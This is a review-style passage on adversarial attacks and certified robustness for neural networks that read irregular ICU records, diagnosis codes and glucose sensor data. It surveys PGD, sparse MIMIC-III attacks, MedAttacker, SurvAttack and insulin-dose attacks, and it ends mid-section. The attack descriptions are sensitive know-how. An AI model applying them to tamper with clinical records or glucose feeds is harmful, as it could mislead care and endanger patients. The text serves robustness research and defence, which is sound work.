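# Adversarial attacks and certified robustness for deep models on irregularly sampled clinical time series

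## Irregular patient records and what robustness means for models that read them

Intensive care units record each patient's heart rate and blood pressure from a bedside monitor, blood chemistry from the laboratory, and fluid volumes that a nurse enters by hand. Researchers train neural networks on these records to estimate the risk that a patient will die in hospital, or to forecast later measurements from earlier ones. The records are irregularly sampled, meaning that staff take measurements at uneven times and most variables have no value at most moments. In *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Irregularly Sampled Medical Time Series*, Sun, Hong and colleagues (2020) attribute part of this irregularity to care itself, because staff test a variable more often while a symptom worsens and stop once the symptom goes.

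Neural networks can fail on inputs that differ only slightly from ones they handle well. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, limited in size, that makes the model's output as wrong as possible. An attack searches for such a change, and verification tries to prove that no change within the size limit can cause a failure. Researchers developed most of these methods on images, which are complete grids of pixels. In a patient record, gaps and timestamps can influence a prediction as well as the measured values, so an attacker could alter any of the three, and a proof has to account for all of them.

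### One record, written out

A hypothetical patient's record covers the first five hours of an intensive-care stay. The monitor records heart rate every hour. A blood sample at 1:20 gives sodium and lactate (an acid that builds up when tissue runs short of oxygen), and a second at 4:40 gives only lactate.

| Time | Heart rate (beats/min) | Lactate (mmol/L) | Sodium (mmol/L) | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
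| 0:00 | 92 | – | – | 1 0 0 |
| 1:00 | 96 | – | – | 1 0 0 |
| 1:20 | – | 2.0 | 138 | 0 1 1 |
| 2:00 | 101 | – | – | 1 0 0 |
| 3:00 | 104 | – | – | 1 0 0 |
| 4:00 | 110 | – | – | 1 0 0 |
| 4:40 | – | 3.5 | – | 0 1 0 |
| 5:00 | 115 | – | – | 1 0 0 |

A model needs the values, the times and the observation mask, which is a table of ones and zeros marking which variables have a reading at each time. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, add the time since each variable's last reading, which can be computed from the times and the mask. At 5:00, this is one hour for heart rate, 20 minutes for lactate, and 3 hours 40 minutes for sodium.

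Nine of the table's 24 cells hold readings, so 62.5% are empty. Real records are emptier. Sun and colleagues report overall missing rates of 80.67% for PhysioNet 2012 and 85.02% for MIMIC-III, the two public data sets that recur in this field.

Gaps in patient records carry information. Che and colleagues found that how often variables were missing in MIMIC-III correlated with both mortality and diagnosis. A doctor who orders a second lactate test is probably worried, whatever the result. Models can learn to rely on these patterns, which an attacker can exploit by adding or deleting readings.

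### How models take in the record

The simplest approach divides the timeline into equal intervals, usually hours, and fills each empty cell with an estimate (imputation). A recurrent network then processes the rows in order, using each new input to update a vector of numbers called the hidden state. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common version, learned gates control how much of the old state is kept. On an hourly grid the invented record has six rows. The 4:40 lactate lands in the same row as the 4:00 heart rate, and sodium needs an estimate in five of the six rows. Mean imputation inserts the average over the training patients, and forward imputation repeats the last reading. With either method, as Che and colleagues point out, the network cannot distinguish estimates from measurements unless it also receives the mask. Adding the mask and the elapsed times raised their area under the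 curve (AUC) for predicting death on MIMIC-III from 0.825 to 0.838. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. More elaborate imputation did not help, and multiple imputation by chained equations, a widely used statistical method, lowered the GRU's AUC to 0.753. The grid also discards data. *Latent ODEs for Irregularly-Sampled Time Series* (Rubanova, Chen and Duvenaud, 2019) estimates that hourly aggregation of the PhysioNet data leaves one-twentieth of the measurements for training, whereas rounding times to the minute leaves half.

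GRU-D, the model that Che and colleagues propose, handles missing values inside the network. When a variable has no reading, GRU-D feeds the recurrent unit a blend of the last value and the training average. The blend shifts towards the average over time, at a rate the model learns for each variable. If the training average for sodium were 140 and the last reading 138, the input would rise towards 140 over the following hours. A second learned decay shrinks the hidden state, and the mask enters each update directly. Che and colleagues use decay because the body regulates many of these variables towards a normal level and old readings lose relevance. GRU-D reached an AUC of 0.853 on MIMIC-III and 0.842 on PhysioNet 2012, the best in that comparison. Its output depends on which variables were measured and when, as well as on their values.

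A latent ODE does away with the grid. Its building block is the neural ODE, in which a network $f_\theta$ gives the rate of change of a hidden state, $dh/dt = f_\theta(h(t))$, and a numerical solver computes the state at whatever time the user wants. In the design of Rubanova and colleagues an encoder called an ODE-RNN summarises the past readings. It alternates between two operations:

$$h_i' = \mathrm{ODESolve}\big(f_\theta,\, h_{i-1},\, (t_{i-1}, t_i)\big), \qquad h_i = \mathrm{RNNCell}(h_i',\, x_i).$$

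For the invented record, the state evolves from 1:00 to 1:20, jumps when the lactate and sodium arrive, evolves for another 40 minutes, and jumps again at the next heart rate. After the last reading, a small network converts the final state into the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and the model draws a starting state $z_0$ from that distribution. A second neural ODE, the decoder, runs $z_0$ forward to the forecast time, where an output layer converts the state into predicted measurements. The solver often uses adaptive step sizes, which makes verification harder.

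The forecast gets all its information about the patient through $z_0$. *A Survey on Principles, Models and Methods for Learning from Irregularly Sampled Time Series* (2020) counts this as a weakness, because the encoder may lose detail from later parts of a series. It also notes that the ODE-RNN handles uneven times but has no built-in way to handle rows in which only some variables have readings, as is the case for nearly every row in hospital data. Rubanova and colleagues therefore supply the mask here as well.

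Rubanova and colleagues' results on PhysioNet 2012 support using the latent ODE mainly for forecasting. When the models had to forecast the second half of a stay from the first, the latent ODE had a mean squared error of 2.23 × 10⁻³, compared with 3.06 × 10⁻³ for a model whose encoder and decoder were both ordinary recurrent networks. For predicting death, the latent ODE had an AUC of 0.829 and GRU-D had 0.818, which they treat as about equal.

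Attention models keep no running state, so they need another way to represent time. They turn each reading into a vector and compute a score for pairs of readings that sets how much one contributes to the representation of the other. *MIRA* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) rotates each vector through angles proportional to its timestamp. The score for two readings then depends on their content and the actual time between them, such as the 40 minutes between the 4:00 heart rate and the 4:40 lactate.

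MIRA is also an example of the foundation models that researchers now build, which are large models trained once on a broad collection of data and then applied to new data sets with little or no further training. Li and colleagues trained it on more than 454 billion time points from public sources, including MIMIC-III, and the largest version has 455 million parameters. A neural ODE after the attention layers carries the state to the requested forecast time. They report forecasting errors 8% lower on average than those of competing models on unfamiliar data sets, and 6% lower on familiar ones. Researchers also still use the older latent ODE. *Generative Modeling of Clinical Time Series via Latent Stochastic Differential Equations* (Aslanimoghanloo, ElGazzar and van Gerven, 2025) used it as a baseline for a model that adds random noise to the dynamics, and the new model forecast better for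 intensive-care patients.

The certified results are for models much smaller than MIRA. In *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023) verified a latent ODE whose decoder state has 20 dimensions. A proof about that network does not apply to MIRA, even though both contain a neural ODE.

### PhysioNet 2012 and MIMIC-III

PhysioNet, an online archive of physiological data, holds the records of a 2012 prediction challenge. They cover 12,000 adult intensive-care stays of at least 48 hours, with up to 42 variables from the first two days. Entrants had to predict from these data which patients would survive their time in hospital. The organisers initially released outcomes for only 4,000 of the stays, and papers have since used different subsets. Che and colleagues used the 4,000 labelled stays with 33 variables, and 554 of those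 patients died. Rubanova and colleagues used 8,000 stays and 37 variables.

Zeqiri and colleagues also used 8,000 stays, kept 35 variables as time series, and rounded times to three minutes. They set aside 400 stays for testing. Their model must forecast a patient's last measurement without data from the 6, 12 or 24 hours before it. Error figures from these papers are not directly comparable because the variables, scaling and rounding differ.

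MIMIC-III is larger and less tidy. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes vital signs, medications, laboratory results, notes and survival data from over 58,000 admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The database has no standard cohort, so each group extracts its own. Che and colleagues drew 19,714 admissions with 99 variables and used the first 48 hours of data to predict death later in the stay (1,716 patients) and to assign 20 categories of diagnosis. *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* also makes death in hospital its first benchmark task. A successor, MIMIC-IV, now covers 94,458 intensive-care stays, according to *M3*, a paper on tools for querying it.

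The two sources are less independent than they seem. PhysioNet 2012 is an extract from MIMIC-II, the predecessor of MIMIC-III, and *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* notes that the PhysioNet patients all come from one hospital system. A finding that holds on both data sets has therefore only been tested on patients from much the same place.

### What an attacker may change

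A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. For the invented patient, one threat model might let the attacker change every recorded value slightly, but not the times or the mask, and give the attacker access to the model's parameters (a white-box attack). Another might let the attacker delete one reading while seeing only the model's outputs (a black-box attack). A model that is robust under one may not be robust under the other. Robustness to an attacker also covers accidental changes of the same kind and size. If no change of up to 0.2 mmol/L in lactate can spoil a prediction, neither can a laboratory error of that size.

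Measuring how slightly a record has changed requires a common scale, because a change of two units means something very different for heart rate than for lactate. Zeqiri and colleagues rescale most variables to a standard deviation of 1 before applying any perturbation. Suppose the standard deviations are 20 beats per minute for heart rate, 2 mmol/L for lactate and 5 mmol/L for sodium, and someone edits three values in the record: the 4:00 heart rate goes from 110 to 112, the second lactate from 3.5 to 3.1, and the sodium from 138 to 139. In standard deviations, the edits are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.2.

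Four commonly used distance measures give different sizes for this change. The table compares the three edits with two other changes to the same record. One moves all nine readings by 0.1 standard deviations, and the other misplaces a decimal point, turning the second lactate from 3.5 into 35.

| Measure | What it computes | Three edits | All nine readings by 0.1 | Decimal slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
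| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.2 | 0.1 | 15.75 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 15.75 |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.5 | 0.9 | 15.75 |
| ℓ0 | number of readings changed | 3 | 9 | 1 |

The three edits and the shift of all nine readings are the same size under ℓ2. The decimal slip is the smallest change under ℓ0 but very large under the other measures. The choice of measure therefore depends on which errors matter. ℓ∞ suits small noise on every instrument at once, while ℓ0 suits a few badly wrong entries.

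The perturbation radius ε is the largest distance that the threat model allows. With ε = 0.1 under ℓ∞, every heart rate may change by up to 2 beats per minute, each lactate by up to 0.2 and the sodium by up to 0.5, all at once and in the most harmful combination. Only the middle change in the table fits within that limit. The intensive-care certificates of Zeqiri and colleagues use ℓ∞ on recorded values. A distance computed only on values does not account for deleted readings or wrong timestamps. A threat model that covers those has to limit them separately, for example by capping how many mask entries may flip or how many minutes a timestamp may shift.

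Robustness also depends on what counts as a successful attack. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the predicted class. Nearly any edit changes a numerical forecast slightly, so Zeqiri and colleagues set a tolerance. They count a forecast as robust if its absolute error stays below 0.01 plus 1.1 times the original error under every allowed perturbation. Their conventionally trained model had an average error of 0.474 when forecasting at least six hours ahead. For a record with that error, the threshold is about 0.531.

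### Attack found, robustness proved, or undecided

Suppose a model estimates the invented patient's risk of death at 0.31 and raises an alarm at 0.50, and a tester wants to know whether perturbations within ε = 0.1 can trigger a false alarm. If an attack finds an altered record that scores 0.57, they can, and anyone can check this by running the model on that record. If a verifier shows that the score stays between 0.22 and 0.44 for every allowed record, no such perturbation can trigger the alarm. This conclusion holds only if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never certifies an input that an attack within the threat model could break.

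Often the attack fails, but the verifier cannot prove the model robust either. For example, the best attack might reach a score of 0.41 while the verifier's bounds run from 0.10 to 0.63. The bounds enclose every score the model can produce on the allowed records, but they usually also include some it cannot, because the verifier simplifies the network to make the calculation possible. It could be that no allowed record scores above 0.45, or that one scores 0.60 and the attack missed it, and these results are not enough to tell which.

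Even many failed attacks are hard to treat as strong evidence that a model is safe, because there are too many allowed records to search. If each of the nine readings sits at the top or bottom of its allowed range, there are 2⁹ = 512 extreme records, which a computer can check in moments. A record with 300 readings has about 10⁹⁰. Checking all of them would still leave the records between the extremes untested, and a nonlinear network's worst case can lie there. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, starts from a random allowed record and repeatedly uses the gradient, the calculated direction in which the error rises fastest, to choose its next step. It returns to the allowed region whenever it leaves. In 200 steps it visits about 200 records, and when the gradient is misleading, the search stalls however many damaging records exist. Zeqiri and colleagues point to earlier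 work in which neural ODEs that had resisted weaker attacks lost much of their apparent robustness to stronger ones.

The two ways of counting follow from this. Empirical robustness is the share of test inputs on which a given attack failed, and it can only fall as attacks improve. Certified robustness is the share for which a proof went through, and it can rise as verifiers get tighter. For a sound verifier the true share lies in between:

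$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{true} \;\le\; \text{empirical}.$$

The gap between the share of records that survive an attack and the share that can be certified can be very wide. Zeqiri and colleagues tested a conventionally trained latent ODE forecasting at least six hours ahead, with ε = 0.05. They found that 54.3% of the test records survived the attack, but the verifier certified 0.0%. The model's true robustness on these records could therefore have been anywhere from 0% to 54.3%. Zeqiri and colleagues leave open whether the surviving records were robust or only harder to attack.

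They also trained the model with verification in mind, using perturbations of up to 0.1. At ε = 0.10, twice the earlier radius, 77.0% of the records survived the attack and the verifier certified 60.4%, leaving 16.6% undecided.

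## Attacks that change recorded values

Most published attacks on recorded values leave the measurement times and the mask unchanged and use the gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each reading.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD comes from research on images. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) trace its development in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε in the direction that raises the error. The basic iterative method takes many smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each one. PGD adds a random start, so repeated runs do not all get stuck at the same point.

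Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, write the PGD update as

$$\delta^{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{k} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, g(\delta^{k})\big)\Big).$$

Here δᵏ holds the change to every reading after k steps, and g is the model's error on the changed record. The gradient ∇g gives the rate at which the error changes with each reading. sgn keeps only the sign of each rate, +1 or −1, and the step size α sets how far each reading moves. Π then returns the result to the nearest point in 𝒮, the set of allowed changes. Under ℓ∞, it cuts any change larger than ε back to that size.

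When ε = 0.1, the attack can change the invented patient's 4:00 heart rate of 110 to any value from 108 to 112. Suppose the random start puts it at 111 and α is 0.025 standard deviations, or half a beat per minute. If the error keeps rising with heart rate, two steps raise the value to 112. A third step would raise it to 112.5, but the projection returns it to 112. In the same three steps, a lactate value whose gradient is negative falls by 0.15 mmol/L, unless it reaches its own limit first.

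Because sgn discards the size of the gradient, each PGD step under ℓ∞ moves a reading that barely affects the prediction as far as one that largely determines it. The attack therefore tends to alter the whole record. This makes it suitable for testing the effect of small noise on every instrument, as Zeqiri and colleagues did with their latent ODE, but poor at finding the two or three entries whose corruption would do the most damage.

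An attacker who sees only a model's outputs must either estimate the gradient or use a method that doesn't need it. Zhang and colleagues test both approaches. Zeroth-order optimisation estimates the gradient by changing one reading at a time slightly and recording how the output changes, which takes hundreds of queries for a long record. SimBA, a simple black-box attack, works without the gradient by trying a change in one direction, keeping it if the error rises, and otherwise trying the opposite direction.

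### A sparse attack on MIMIC-III

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, looked for small sets of entries that could overturn a prediction of death in hospital. (This is a different Sun from the lead author of the 2020 review.) They wanted to show hospital staff which measurements deserve a second check. They also argued against changing many entries at once, because with enough small edits the record can come to describe a patient with a different disease.

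Their attack looks for an altered record X̃ that minimises

$$\max\big\{ Z_{y}(\tilde X) - Z_{\tilde y}(\tilde X),\; -\kappa \big\} \;+\; \lambda \,\lVert \tilde X - X \rVert_1 .$$

X is the original record. Z_y and Z_ỹ are the network's raw scores, called logits, for the class it currently predicts and the class the attacker wants. If the network scores "survives" at 1.2 and "dies" at 0.4, the margin between them is 0.8, and the prediction flips once the margin falls below zero. The constant κ, usually 0, sets how far past zero the attack should push the margin. The second term adds a penalty of λ for each unit of change in any entry. Most entries stay unchanged because changing them would lower the margin by less than the penalty added.

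The algorithm alternates a gradient step on the margin with an operation called soft thresholding, which shrinks each entry's deviation a from its original value:

$$S_\lambda(a) = \mathrm{sgn}(a)\cdot\max(|a| - \lambda,\, 0).$$

With λ = 0.02, a deviation of 0.015 becomes 0, 0.05 becomes 0.03, and −0.05 becomes −0.03. The formula in the paper omits the signs, so it would erase every downward change. The two-sided form given here fits the paper's description and its results, in which the attack lowers creatinine and sodium.

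The search stops as soon as the prediction flips. A higher λ produces fewer but larger changes, so Sun and colleagues ran the attack at several values of λ and kept the record with the lowest √(m² + 2p²), where m is the largest change and p is the share of entries changed. For example, this rule would keep a record with 3% of its entries changed by up to 0.15, which scores 0.16, over one with half its entries changed by up to 0.03, which scores 0.71.

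The study used 37,559 series from MIMIC-III, each with six vital signs and 13 laboratory tests in 48 hourly steps, and rescaled every variable to run from 0 to 1. The model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a gated recurrent network similar to the GRU, and it predicted death with an AUC of 0.91. The study attacked only the series of patients whom the model had classified correctly.

The attack changed more than half of the model's survival predictions to death by altering about 3% of a record's 912 entries (about 27), none by more than 0.15 of the variable's range. Changing predictions from death to survival was harder, and is also more dangerous for a hospital because it hides a dying patient. The model's bias toward predicting death may explain part of the difference in difficulty. Sun and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of deaths and survivals, although only 11.1% of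 the patients died, and 59% of the patients it predicted would die survived. Many correctly classified survivors may already have been close to the decision boundary.

Sun and colleagues removed outliers with a standard quartile rule before rescaling. For a variable with a bell-shaped distribution, this leaves a range about 5.4 standard deviations wide, so a change of 0.15 of the range is about 0.8 standard deviations. With the spreads assumed for the invented patient, that is 16 beats per minute or 4 mmol/L of sodium. In standard deviations, the change is eight times the radius of 0.10 in Zeqiri and colleagues' certificates. The average change was much smaller, below 0.02 of the range. Because the attack had no fixed cap, its results do not give an empirical robustness at any particular ε.

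The treatment of missing data raises a more serious doubt. Before training or attacking the model, Sun and colleagues filled every gap with the average of the patient's readings for that variable. If a laboratory measured sodium twice in 48 hours, the network received 48 sodium values, 46 of them estimates. The attack can change any one of these values without changing the others. Nobody could produce that record by tampering with a real result, because changing either measurement would shift the average and therefore all 46 estimates. Sun and colleagues do not report how many of the attacked entries were measurements. Many were probably estimates, since 13 of the 19 variables are laboratory tests, which staff rarely run every hour.

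### Which measurements the attack used

To compare variables, Sun and colleagues define a susceptibility score for each variable at each hour. The score is the largest change that any patient's attack made to that entry, multiplied by the share of patients whose attack changed it. For example, if the largest change to sodium at hour 48 were 0.4 and attacks changed that entry in 10% of patients, the score would be 0.04. A variable's total is the sum of its scores over the 48 hours.

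In attacks from "survives" to "dies", sodium had the highest total (0.64), followed by arterial carbon dioxide pressure (0.61) and bicarbonate (0.57). Lactate ranked sixteenth of 19 (0.08). In attacks from "dies" to "survives", creatinine, a marker of kidney function, had the highest total (1.95), and lactate ranked third. Temperature ranked near the bottom in both directions.

A variable scores high if the attack uses it often, which suggests weakness, but also if some patient's prediction flipped only after a very large change, which suggests resistance. This may be why the totals are highest for the direction that was harder to attack. Sun and colleagues suggest that clinicians could use the scores to decide how often to repeat expensive tests, but this goes well beyond the evidence because the scores describe the weak points of one network. For one patient in the paper, lowering creatinine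 helped turn a predicted survival into a predicted death, although high creatinine usually signals failing kidneys.

The attack changed recent entries more often than old ones, with some exceptions such as respiratory rate and oxygen saturation. Later work supports this finding. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that the points closest to the forecast were the most vulnerable in large forecasting models. Attacks on sequences of hospital visits also concentrate on the last visit.

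### Attacks on diagnosis codes

Many records consist of visits, each with a list of standard codes for the patient's diagnoses. The smallest edit an attacker can make is to swap, add or remove a whole code, because codes, unlike numeric measurements, cannot be changed by a small amount.

An, Xiao and colleagues introduced LAVA, a white-box attack on electronic health records, in 2019. Ye, Luo and colleagues argued in *MedAttacker* (2021) that companies keep their models' parameters private, so they built an attack that needs only the risk score. They tested it on models that predict heart failure, kidney disease or dementia from insurance claims. An average patient had about 40 visits with four or five codes each. The attack had access to 20 of the visits and could replace at most five codes.

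MedAttacker first estimates each visit's importance by comparing the model's score with and without that visit, using only the visits up to that point. It then removes each code in turn and records how much the score changes. These differences become the starting probabilities for choosing a visit and then a code within it. For the chosen code, the attack tries up to ten replacements from the same diagnostic category and keeps the one that changes the score most. It uses each result to adjust the probabilities for the next attempt, a form of reinforcement learning. Choosing at random from these probabilities lets the attack find combinations it would miss if it always took the highest-scoring code.

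In one example, an attack lowered a patient's heart-failure score from 0.70 to 0.33 by replacing three codes. It changed alcohol abuse to another alcohol-related code, low back pain to a neck complaint, and chronic airway obstruction to a form of bronchitis.

Ye and colleagues attacked three models: HiTANet, which explicitly uses the time between visits; Retain, a recurrent network; and SAnD, which relies on attention.

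| Attack | Model | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | HiTANet | 1.62% | 1.25% | 1.68% |
| MedAttacker | HiTANet | 23.05% | 21.89% | 26.83% |
| MedAttacker | Retain | 8.98% | 8.84% | 14.68% |
| MedAttacker | SAnD | 3.46% | 12.93% | 4.40% |
| LAVA | Retain | 12.34% | 10.85% | 11.39% |

These rates are far below the "more than half" that Sun and colleagues report for continuous values. Part of the gap arises because Ye and colleagues divide by the whole test set, including patients the model had already misclassified. If a model classified 80% of patients correctly, a rate of 23% over the whole test set would be 29% of the correctly classified patients. The share of the record that changes does not explain the rest, since five codes out of about 164 is again 3%. Lack of access to the model does not seem to explain it either, because LAVA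 uses gradients and still succeeds on only 11 to 12% of patients. The most likely reason is that codes can be changed in fewer ways. An attack can shift an LSTM's continuous input by any amount in either direction, whereas MedAttacker chooses from ten replacements. No experiment has compared the two kinds of record under matched conditions.

Larger attack budgets raise success rates. MedAttacker succeeded against HiTANet on 30.52% of the heart-failure test set with 15 replacements instead of five, and on 31.33% with five replacements but access to 40 visits.

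*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) set no fixed number of edits, and the damage was much greater. It attacked models that predict the time until a patient develops acute kidney injury, using records of about 77,800 patients from a university hospital. The attack can add, remove or replace diagnosis and drug codes. It ranks possible edits by how much each one shifts the predicted time, favoring those that keep the record similar to the original, and applies them in order until it succeeds or the record has changed too much. This takes about 18 seconds per patient.

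The attack's success was measured with the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attack lowered the index for a model called CoxCC from 0.71 to 0.08, so it reversed nearly the whole ranking. A hospital that used such a ranking to allocate intensive-care beds would put the least urgent patients first.

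That result depends on the generous assumption that the attacker knows the patients' true outcomes, which SurvAttack uses to decide whose predicted time to raise or lower. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues argue that an attacker might learn who is urgent from doctors' judgement or an earlier accurate prediction. Much of the fall came from swapping the ranking of patients who developed kidney injury with that of patients who had no recorded injury. Among the 565 patients with a recorded injury, CoxCC's index fell only from 0.55 to 0.46, though two other models dropped from above 0.6 to about 0.06.

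### Attacks on forecasts

A classifier has a boundary to cross. A forecaster has none, so the attacker either makes the error as large as possible or steers the forecast towards a chosen curve. Zhang and colleagues did both to six foundation models for time series. They limited the attack in two ways at once:

$$\mathcal{S} = \{\delta : \lVert\delta\rVert_0 \le rL,\; \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon\}.$$

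L is the number of time steps in the input, r is the share of them that may change, and ε is the largest change allowed at any one step. With 128 steps and r = 0.25, the attacker may edit 32 values. Finding the best 32 takes a lot of computation, so the attack changes the last 32, where tests showed the models were most sensitive.

PGD multiplied the error of one model, TimesFM, by up to about 50. This figure is an average over attack budgets, the largest of which allowed a change at every time step equal to the series' own variance, or one standard deviation for standardised data. The errors of the other three models with reported PGD results never rose to more than 2.6 times the original. Longer inputs made forecasts more accurate but also gave the attacker more values to change. When Zhang and colleagues extended the input from 128 to 512 steps and let PGD change half of them, the error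 grew more than sevenfold.

TimeMoE, a model that sends each input through a selection of smaller networks, seemed the hardest to attack with PGD on most data sets. But SimBA, an attack that uses no gradients, did more damage than PGD on all eight, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated TimeMoE's robustness. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the switching between networks disrupts the gradient that PGD relies on.

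Attacks with stronger objectives can also beat PGD. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) steers forecasts towards a target by adapting the Carlini–Wagner attack, the source of the logit margin that Sun and colleagues used. It adds a term that compares the frequencies in the series as well as the values. On one data set, the forecast's average distance from the target was 0.262 under PGD and 0.198 under the new attack. The paper labels this data set and three related ones "Health", but they contain readings from electricity transformers.

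All of these attacks treat each forecast as a separate problem. A hospital system that forecasts every hour from the last 24 hours of data uses the 4:00 heart rate in 24 successive forecasts. PGD, run separately on each, might raise that heart rate to 112 for one forecast and lower it to 108 for the next. The database holds only one value for 4:00, so an attacker could not make both changes. Su and colleagues identify this problem and require one perturbation per moment, shared by every window that contains it. Their method sums the gradients from all those windows before choosing the direction of the perturbation.

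With each value limited to a 10% change, the consistent attack raised the average squared error of four forecasting models on electricity-transformer data by 10.9%. PGD raised it by 4.6% after Su and colleagues made it consistent by picking one of its contradictory values at random. On road-traffic data, PGD did not increase the error of one of the models. Published error increases from window-by-window attacks may therefore overstate what an attacker could do to a running system.

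The consistent attack still uses information that an attacker altering a live feed at 4:00 would not have. Some of the windows that contain the 4:00 reading end many hours later, and the gradients also depend on the outcomes that followed. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) restricts the attacker to a buffer of recent data and to fewer than 10% of time steps, and reports errors up to 2.42 times those of a baseline on household power data. It calculates the error only at the attacked steps, which are those where the model's prediction interval is widest. A wide interval normally indicates uncertainty, not confidence as the paper assumes, so errors at those steps would probably be high even without an attack.

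None of these forecasting studies from 2025 and 2026 uses patient records. For continuous hospital data, the 2018 results remain important despite their flaws, and the main later work is by Zeqiri and colleagues.

### False glucose readings

People with type 1 diabetes often wear a sensor that measures glucose every few minutes. *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) describes a system in which a neural network forecasts glucose from these readings, an app calculates an insulin dose from the forecast, and a pump delivers the dose once the patient approves it. A forecast that is too high leads to too much insulin, which can lower glucose enough to cause seizures, unconsciousness or death.

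*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) presents an attack on an LSTM that forecasts glucose. The attacker replaces normal or low glucose readings with values above 125 mg/dL if the patient is fasting, or above 180 mg/dL after a meal, so that the LSTM forecasts high glucose. *Learning from the Good Ones* uses the same thresholds and tests the attack on OhioT1DM, a data set with 12 patients. Both papers use URET, a toolkit that generates altered inputs for many types of data.

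These changes are large. A fasting patient at 65 mg/dL needs sugar, but under the attack the network would receive a reading nearly twice the true value. Almost any forecaster would go wrong on such input, including one that only extends the recent trend. The attacks therefore show what happens when an attacker controls the sensor data, but show little about whether the network is sensitive to small errors.

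*ReLUSyn* (2021) considers a network that sets the insulin dose directly. It reads the last 37 glucose and insulin values, about three hours of data, and usually recommends no insulin. The attacker looks for changes to the recorded values that make the network repeatedly recommend a dose just below the permitted maximum. A limit on single doses would not stop this, because each dose stays within the limit.

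Hardware experiments show that tampering with the readings is feasible. In *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, researchers connected a commercial glucose sensor to a simulated patient and used a custom smartphone app to overwrite the sensor's stored values, without any adversarial search.

It is less clear how many patients such attacks could reach. According to *GlucOS* (2024), a design for safer insulin-delivery software, no automated delivery system used deep neural networks in mid-2024, and existing systems relied on simpler statistical methods, partly because a misprediction could kill. However, *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* compares its target to d-Nav, which it describes as LSTM-based and which the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared. The two accounts are compatible because d-Nav recommends doses but patients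 inject the insulin themselves.

### Whether the altered records are plausible

A common objection to this research is that many altered records could not come from a living patient. Small edits to an image still leave an image, but physiological variables depend on each other. The acidity of arterial blood (pH), its carbon dioxide pressure and its bicarbonate obey a fixed equation:

$$\mathrm{pH} = 6.1 + \log_{10}\frac{\text{bicarbonate}}{0.03 \times \text{CO}_2\text{ pressure}}.$$

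The Henderson–Hasselbalch equation relates pH to bicarbonate and carbon dioxide. With bicarbonate at 24 mmol/L and carbon dioxide at 40 mmHg, the pH is 7.40. If an attacker raises carbon dioxide to 48 mmHg without changing the other two values, the pH should be 7.32, and a simple check would expose the edit. Sun and colleagues include all three variables but treat them as independent. In their attacks that change the prediction from survival to death, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate rank second and third, while pH ranks twelfth. However, their averaged estimates for missing values would already break the equation in many records, so a check on the model's input could not distinguish these attacks from ordinary imputation.

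Researchers have proposed several constraints on these changes. Sun and colleagues penalise the total amount of change. Su and colleagues scale the limit to each value. They also describe earlier attacks that edit only the most important time steps or keep the altered series close in shape to the original. Ye and colleagues allow replacements only within the same diagnostic category.

Codes in the same category may rarely occur in the same patient, as Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues point out. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes, for example, are neighbours in the coding system, but almost no patient has both. SurvAttack therefore accepts a new code only if it often occurs with the original one in real records. A separate network then compares the whole record before and after the attack, and the similarity must stay above 0.90. This is the most elaborate constraint of the group, but it still lets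 through edits that a doctor would notice. The code that SurvAttack added most often, in 12.4% of attacks, was for a heart attack.

An implausible record can still matter if the concern is accidental error, because a misplaced decimal point or a detached sensor can produce physiologically impossible values that a model has to handle or reject. However, a successful attack that relies on an implausible record may be irrelevant to real patients. A proof that covers every record within ε includes the plausible ones, so it remains valid, but implausible records may prevent the verifier from certifying a patient.

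## Attacks through missing values and measurement times

An attacker can change a prediction by deleting a reading, adding one or changing a reading's timestamp, without altering any measured value. This can work because staff's decisions about when to measure reflect how ill they think the patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in class 4 of the standard anaesthetic risk scale (severe, life-threatening disease) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as patients in class 1 (healthy).

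### What the timing of a test predicts

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) compared how well the timing and the results of laboratory tests predicted three-year survival, using the records of all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated in one year. For 233 of 272 tests, whether the test had been ordered at all was associated with survival, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Tested patients usually had lower survival, but they had higher survival for 22 tests, including the cholesterol tests that doctors order at routine check-ups.

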